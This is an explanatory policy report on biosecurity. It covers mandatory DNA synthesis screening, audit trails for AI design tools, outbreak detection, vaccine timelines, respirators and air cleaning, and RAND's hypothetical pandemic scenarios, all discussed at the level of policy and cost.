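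Two further gaps would remain even if every mail-order company screened. First, buyers can make DNA in their own laboratories with machines called benchtop synthesizers. Few are in use so far, and IFP argues that manufacturers could build in controls now for much less than it would cost to alter thousands of machines later. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing them. Second, a customer can divide an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Closing this gap would require suppliers to share records, and work on a clearinghouse for this has only begun.

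### The law in December 2026

American policy began with voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024, the White House issued a framework that required recipients of federal life-science research funding to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. However, suppliers vouched for their own compliance, and IFP reports that independent tests later found some suppliers' screening inadequate.

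In May 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked in a letter whether a replacement existed. The White House released one, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, describes the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026).

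Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA, with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both screening systems and suppliers, rather than take a supplier's word, as before. Benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, apart from limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

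The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, so the stronger checks are not yet working. Its main limit is that it does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with only private customers still has little reason to pay for screening. According to Wang, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that companies will screen everyone anyway but thinks that the policy does not solve the problem of divided orders. Gronvall notes that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones.

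Screening now depends heavily on NIST, which has to keep both the list and the tests current as design tools improve. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly, and the policy makes the agency's duties subject to available funding. Relying on a single official list also means that one flaw in it could cause screening to fail at many suppliers at once.

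Congress could extend the rules to private buyers. NTI wants it to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines selling to American or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years. Neither bill had become law by mid-November. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is aiming for a new law early in the next Congress.

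The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would mostly reduce regulation, but IFP describes synthesis screening as a core security provision of the package. *Closing the implementation gap*, a July 2026 paper, calls for a single EU framework covering sequence screening and customer checks. Britain has so far relied on guidance, and the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses buyers as well as sellers. IFP reports that a 2025 British government strategy made mandatory screening a priority.

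National rules can also affect suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American conditions on market access may spread screening through commercial pressure, without a treaty. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

Reaching the 80% target will probably depend heavily on that pressure. By IFP's count, the United States and the European Union together have only 36% of gene-length suppliers. Adding China brings the total to about 70%, still short of the target even if every company in all three complies. The rest would have to come from mandates elsewhere or from companies that screen voluntarily.

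### What mandatory screening costs

Comparing sequences is cheap, and free tools exist, but human work costs more. *Competitive Compliance* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) makes this point about reviewing flagged sequences, and IFP makes it about checking customers. According to a study that IFP cites, a human reviewer costs $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check costs $1.18 and is at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs between $70 and $210, so for a new customer placing one order, the human check adds between 7% and 20% to the price, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. Checking regular customers would cost less per order if the supplier does not repeat the full check each time.

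Screening also burdens researchers. False alarms delay experiments, and a scientist who uses three suppliers currently has to pass three separate checks. IFP suggests a credential that several suppliers would accept. Esvelt expects the new American policy to create a lot of work for biosafety staff at research institutions.

The most specific estimate of the benefits comes from an analysis of Britain by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. IFP reports that the analysis found each £1 spent on mandatory screening would avoid £3.50 in economic damage, illness and death. The net benefit would be £150 million a year over 20 years, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. The benefits are much harder to estimate than the costs. They depend on how likely a deliberate pandemic would be without screening and how much of that risk screening removes, and IFP knows of no case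 in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

Still, screening would roughly pay for itself even if the true benefit were only a third of the estimate. The case for making it mandatory is even stronger, because a company that screens voluntarily pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. Some suppliers want a mandate for this reason. Members of the industry consortium were among those who signed an open letter to Congress in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

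Industry support is also a reason for some caution. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, as a risk. For example, large suppliers could favor requirements that smaller competitors struggle to meet. AEI argues that uniform standards would prevent capture. This seems plausible if the standards specify what screening must achieve and free tools can achieve it.

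### Checking how a sequence was designed

The new American policy puts duties on suppliers and their customers, not on the developers of biological design tools. A supplier therefore learns what a sequence is and who wants it, but usually not how it was designed. Dettman and colleagues at RAND proposed, among other strategies, examining audit logs before synthesis. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) later described how such logs might work. Berke also co-authored the earlier paper.

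Under their proposal, each design tool would record how it produced a sequence. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so an altered entry would no longer match the code in the next one. A key held in the computer's hardware would sign the record to show where it came from, and a shared log would accept new entries but never delete old ones. The customer would submit the record with the order, and the supplier could verify it before making the DNA.

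This would give suppliers information that does not depend on resemblance to a known pathogen, so it might help with the unfamiliar designs that matching is likely to miss. A reviewer could also clear an unusual but legitimate order more quickly if the trail showed that it came from a consistent research project.

Berke and colleagues regard the technical parts as mature. They expect the main difficulties to be that no organization exists to run the shared system, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and few institutions have the staff to read the records and act on them. They recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology. They also recommend a voluntary pilot among suppliers.

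Even with better governance, an audit log can show that nobody has altered the record, but not what the designer intended. Many design tools are open source, so a user could run a copy that keeps no log, and many legitimate sequences come from nature or from older methods that never produced one. A missing log would be suspicious only if nearly all honest customers supplied one. Until then, audit logs are likely to be more useful for speeding up legitimate orders than for catching dangerous ones.

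## Detecting an outbreak and limiting the harm

### From a sample to a decision

Once a pathogen gets past every preventive control, the harm depends on how soon health authorities notice it and how well they respond. In the United States, the first sign would probably come from hospitals. Federal systems monitor emergency department visits for unusual patterns, which is called syndromic surveillance. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, explains that these systems gave little early warning of COVID-19 because many people had to fall ill and seek care before a signal appeared, and because the disease arrived during flu season with similar symptoms.

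Laboratories can identify a patient's disease if a test exists and they are allowed to use it. The first American COVID-19 test gave invalid results because it was contaminated during manufacture, and federal policy at first kept hospitals and universities from using their own tests on patients without emergency authorization. South Korea detected its first case on the same day as the United States, but it already had a procedure for authorizing tests quickly. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that laboratories in both countries had the same technology.

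Wastewater testing works even if nobody sees a doctor, because infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material into the sewers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the virus showed up in wastewater four to seven days before clinical cases surged. However, the national wastewater monitoring system has mainly used PCR, which looks for genetic sequences chosen in advance and can miss a pathogen nobody expected. BioWatch, a federal network of about 600 air samplers that began in 2003, also uses PCR and has the same limitation. It takes 12 to 36 hours to establish whether a captured agent is a threat.

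Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample, whatever organism it came from. Software sets aside the sequences it can match to known organisms, then looks for unfamiliar ones that keep appearing or become more common each day. RAND researchers describe such a system in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025). A more sensitive alarm goes off earlier but produces more false positives. Even a correct alarm shows only that something new is spreading, not how dangerous it is. Analysts have to investigate, and then officials have to decide whether to impose costly restrictions, perhaps before anyone is visibly ill.

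RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* compares several ways of adding to existing surveillance. Environmental sampling improved detection most in the main scenario, followed by wearable devices. Their advantage over syndromic surveillance shrank for diseases that spread easily, became infectious quickly or caused symptoms in most people, probably because such diseases soon send many people to emergency departments. The new methods therefore help most with outbreaks that hospitals would be slow to notice.

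### What a delay costs

Suppose an outbreak has infected 100 people and doubles every four days. If nobody acts for four weeks, infections double seven times, to 12,800. At that rate, an outbreak detected four days earlier is half the size, and one detected seven days earlier is less than a third of the size.

Real outbreaks don't keep doubling at a constant rate, because people change their behavior and fewer remain to be infected. In the example, if precautions lengthened the doubling time to eight days, infections would rise only about 11-fold in the same four weeks. An early warning saves lives only if it leads to such precautions. The layering formula in the first section treats detection as either in time or too late, but in practice every week of delay reduces the share of harm that a vaccine can still prevent.

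### From a genome to a vaccination

Getting a vaccine to the public takes much longer than warning of an outbreak. Scientists first identify the pathogen and read its genome. They then choose a part of the pathogen for the immune system to recognize and design a vaccine around that part. Animal studies and small human trials test safety and dose, and larger trials test whether the vaccine works. Manufacturers have to produce and check hundreds of millions of doses, and health services have to deliver them. Some of these steps can overlap. In 2020, companies began manufacturing before their trials had finished, and governments bore much of the financial risk.

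The 100 Days Mission is an international goal to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, now promotes it partly on security grounds. CEPI's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) argues that the capabilities needed to meet this goal would also protect military forces and help deter the use of biological weapons. CEPI is working with RAND and Brown University's Pandemic Center to identify where health and defense agencies should cooperate.

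The 2022 American biodefense strategy set a similar target and allowed another 30 days to make enough vaccine for the whole population, for a total of 130 days. Patel and colleagues call this ambitious and point out that decades of attempts have failed to produce an effective vaccine against many pathogens.

COVID-19 vaccines took much longer than the target. The first received emergency authorization about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record, and all American adults became eligible for vaccination only in April 2021, about 15 months after publication. Those vaccines also benefited from years of earlier work on related coronaviruses. An outbreak that doubled every four days without slowing would, on paper, grow about six billion-fold in 130 days, so even a vaccine that met the target would come too late unless other measures had slowed the outbreak.

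The United States has since given up some of its work on the fastest method, messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines. These carry genetic instructions for making part of a pathogen, and a manufacturer can change the instructions while keeping most of the production process. In August 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It let some late-stage contracts finish but said it would start no new mRNA projects at its biomedical preparedness agency, BARDA. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Their protection against catching COVID-19 did fade quickly, but they did much better at preventing severe illness and death, which matters most in an emergency.

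Private companies and other governments can continue the work, but the cancellation makes it less likely that the United States will have tested prototypes ready for a new virus. A year later, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues called for sustained funding, including through BARDA, for adaptable vaccine methods and for prototypes against the virus families most likely to cause epidemics.

### How much AI can speed up

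AI could shorten parts of this process. The Belfer Center suggests that AI analysis, combined with wastewater monitoring and sequencing, could reduce the time between noticing an anomaly and coordinating a response. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), wants investment in AI-enabled surveillance, but adds that the datasets, testing facilities and trained staff must exist before a crisis. AI tools that predict protein structures can also help researchers design vaccines and drugs.

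Faster vaccine design would not have made much difference in 2020. Moderna settled the sequence of its COVID-19 vaccine about two days after the genome became public, and eliminating that step would have saved less than 1% of the 11 months before authorization. Better design tools could matter much more for a disease like HIV, where nobody has found a vaccine design that works. They could also help in an emergency if developers used them to pick candidates that are less likely to fail in trials.

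The later steps depend on people, factories and the immune system. Vaccine trials take time because volunteers must develop immunity and researchers must watch for side effects. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore propose a national authority for emergency trials, with major hospitals keeping trial staff and contracts ready. They also want a reserve of manufacturing capacity modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which American airlines commit aircraft for use in military emergencies. They warn that the United States depends increasingly on China for drug ingredients.

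### Masks and clean air

Respirators and air cleaning can help from the first day of an outbreak because they remove airborne particles, whatever the pathogen. Patel's team focused on these physical defenses because a suitable vaccine is unlikely to exist that early. It aimed to protect about 16 million "vital workers", who keep services such as food, water and electricity running.

The team's main choice is the elastomeric half-mask respirator, a reusable mask with a flexible seal and replaceable filters. Some models filter exhaled as well as inhaled air, so they also protect other people. Workplaces could clean the air with better ventilation, portable filters or germicidal ultraviolet light. Engineers measure the effect in equivalent air changes per hour, and a rate of one removes or inactivates about 63% of the pathogens in a room's air within an hour.

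For a very infectious airborne pathogen, Patel's team estimated that workers would need

**Inward protection × outward protection × air changes per hour ≥ 100,000**

A mask's inward protection is the factor by which it reduces what its wearer inhales, and its outward protection is the factor by which it reduces what an infected wearer releases. If both are 200, 2.5 air changes per hour are enough (200 × 200 × 2.5 = 100,000).

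Sixteen million respirators and 10 million portable air cleaners would cost about $900 million if the government bought them over several years, or $1.8 billion if it needed them within one year. These estimates exclude storage and replacement costs, and the respirator filters last only two to five years. In 2025, the team knew of no evidence that the United States had enough of either.

The calculation depends heavily on how well the masks fit. The inward factor of 200 comes from tests in simulated work, and the team assumed that the outward factor would be the same. American workplace regulators assign this type of mask a factor of only 10, a cautious figure meant to cover nearly all users. With a factor of 10 in both directions, the same workplace would need 1,000 air changes an hour, far more than portable filters can deliver. Most pathogens would require much less protection than this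 one, but the comparison shows why fit testing and practice matter as much as the number of masks stockpiled.

Patel and colleagues suggest testing the whole system in isolated military barracks by protecting some of them and comparing how fast common respiratory infections spread in the protected and unprotected barracks. If the equipment failed to slow these infections, it could not stop a worse disease either, but it might still fail against a worse disease even if it passed the test.

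### RAND's three outbreaks

The same 2025 analysis examines three hypothetical outbreaks chosen to overwhelm current defenses. In each, everyone infected dies without effective treatment. The researchers are not confident that such pathogens are biologically possible. They chose these cases to provide a safety margin, since a defense that could handle them would also cope with milder outbreaks.

The scenarios make pessimistic assumptions about the pathogen but optimistic ones about society. They assume that the government acts as soon as it detects the threat, everyone complies, and no vital worker stays home out of fear or to care for relatives. In the fast and silent scenarios, a vaccine for the whole population is ready 130 days after detection. The goal is to keep at least half of vital workers free of infection until a vaccine arrives, a threshold that the researchers acknowledge is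 arbitrary.

| Scenario | What it defeats | When half of vital workers would be infected | Main protection proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Vaccines and current stocks of equipment | Day 79 | Respirators and air cleaning |
| Silent | Detection based on symptoms | Day 44 | The same, plus large-scale sequencing |
| Saturating | Vaccines and ordinary protective equipment | Not estimated | Filtered shelters and sealed suits |

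In the fast scenario, infections double every 3.43 days even under strict lockdown, a rate taken from early 2020 in China's Hubei province. Half of vital workers are infected well before the vaccine is ready, so masks and clean air have to protect these workers until then.

The silent outbreak spreads widely before anyone has recognizable symptoms. Nobody takes precautions, and infections double every 1.6 days. The researchers propose sequencing 10,000 nasal swabs a day from volunteers, along with wastewater from aircraft at ten major airports, at an estimated annual cost of about $129 million for the swabs and $131 million for the wastewater. The amount of sequencing needed is uncertain, and the report's own figures differ. Its detailed calculation requires about 515 million sequencing reads a day from swabs and 90 billion from wastewater, but its summary gives 16 million and 145 billion.

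This system would raise the alarm when about 1% of the population, or 3.4 million Americans, had been infected. That is barely early enough to save most vital workers. Infections would grow by roughly 50% with each day officials spent deciding, and would reach half the population about nine days after the alarm. The assumption of an immediate response therefore matters more here than in the fast scenario. It is also less believable, because officials would have to shut down the country over a disease nobody could see.

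In the saturating scenario, a microbe multiplies in the environment and contaminates outdoor air, and no drug or vaccine is available for at least a year. People would have to live in sealed buildings with filtered air, and vital workers would need suits with their own air supply to go outside. Averaged over the year, shelters and equipment together would have to reduce exposure about 100 million-fold. The researchers know of no shelter that anyone has tested to that standard, and they mainly recommend research and prototypes.

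Patel and colleagues conclude that physical defenses against all three outbreaks are plausible and that governments could afford useful first steps. Their conclusion is well supported for the fast scenario, where the equipment exists and the main obstacles are money, logistics and cooperation. It is more tentative for the silent scenario, and for the saturating one it is little more than a research proposal. None of the three calculations predicts how an actual population would behave.

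### Whether attackers have the advantage

In another 2025 RAND study, Casey Aveggio and colleagues examined whether biology favors attackers or defenders. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a summary by the blogger Stephen Turner, they identified five broad differences, four of which favor attackers. Pathogens spread faster than defenders can develop and distribute vaccines. An attack costs less than the defenses against it. An attacker can choose one pathogen, time and place, while defenders must prepare for many. An attacker can also fail repeatedly, whereas a single failure by defenders could be catastrophic. Defenders have better access to money, equipment and expertise, but cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode this advantage.

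Counting the differences between attackers and defenders does not show how much each one matters. Physical protection weakens several of them. A mask that filters any airborne pathogen reduces the need to prepare separately for each one, and people can wear it before a vaccine exists. Defenders can survive a failure of prevention if the response is good enough. Whether an attacker can fail and try again depends partly on whether suppliers report suspicious orders and the police follow them up.

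Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks biology favors attack but that better technology might eventually change this, according to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Whether AI brings that change will depend heavily on the slow steps described above. An attacker's physical work is also slow, but the attacker can take as long as necessary before defenders know they need to respond.

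*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND, reports the results of ten exercises on how the United States should respond to AI-enabled biological threats. The 119 participants included senior government officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally released an AI-generated virus, which caused a pandemic while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons.

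Participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. Their other recommendations depended on whether they thought AI strengthened existing threats or fundamentally changed them, and whether they preferred to restrict models or pursue particular attackers. Their agreement on surveillance is useful evidence of what experienced officials would want in a crisis. But the scenario included a pandemic, which draws attention to early warning, and a ranking of needs does not show whether an extra dollar would achieve more in surveillance or in synthesis screening.

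### Prevention or resilience

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would organize American strategy around resilience, meaning limiting the damage from an outbreak and recovering quickly. They also support controls on AI models and DNA synthesis, but consider it unrealistic to rely on prevention alone. The strongest reason to give priority to physical protection, such as respirators, is that it works equally well against a pathogen from a state laboratory, a terrorist group or an animal, whether or not anyone used AI. RAND's proposed restrictions on information and materials, by contrast, would do little to stop a capable state.

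Guerra's team at RAND puts prevention first and, as Axios notes, treats preparedness as a form of deterrence. This is partly because the August 2026 plan focuses on events at least ten times as large as COVID-19, in which even a successful response could leave millions dead. In the silent scenario, for example, 3.4 million Americans would already carry a lethal infection when an alarm designed for that outbreak went off.

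That is a good argument for prevention but a weak one against buying protective equipment, which is cheap compared with a pandemic. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that COVID-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output. If a $1.8 billion stockpile averted just 1% of a loss that size, it would be worth its purchase price if the chance of needing it during its useful life exceeded about 1.3%. Storage, replacement and poor use would raise that threshold. Shelters for an entire population are much harder to justify on these grounds, because they would cost far more and nobody knows whether they would work.

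Sherwood-Randall's team agrees with Guerra that limiting the damage can deter attackers. The team adds that this could work even when investigators cannot tell who was responsible, a situation that seriously weakens threats to retaliate. But some attackers would be satisfied with panic or a handful of deaths, so they would not be deterred. Others might choose a less prepared country, and a contagious disease could still spread from there to the United States.

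Nobody can count the attacks that preparedness has discouraged, so its value as a deterrent will remain largely a matter of judgment. Its value in an outbreak is easier to test. Governments could buy different things depending on which benefit they use to justify the spending. A program meant mainly to deter attackers needs visible stockpiles and well-publicized exercises, while one meant to save lives also needs replacement filters, fit testing and staff to run hospital trials, which few attackers would notice.
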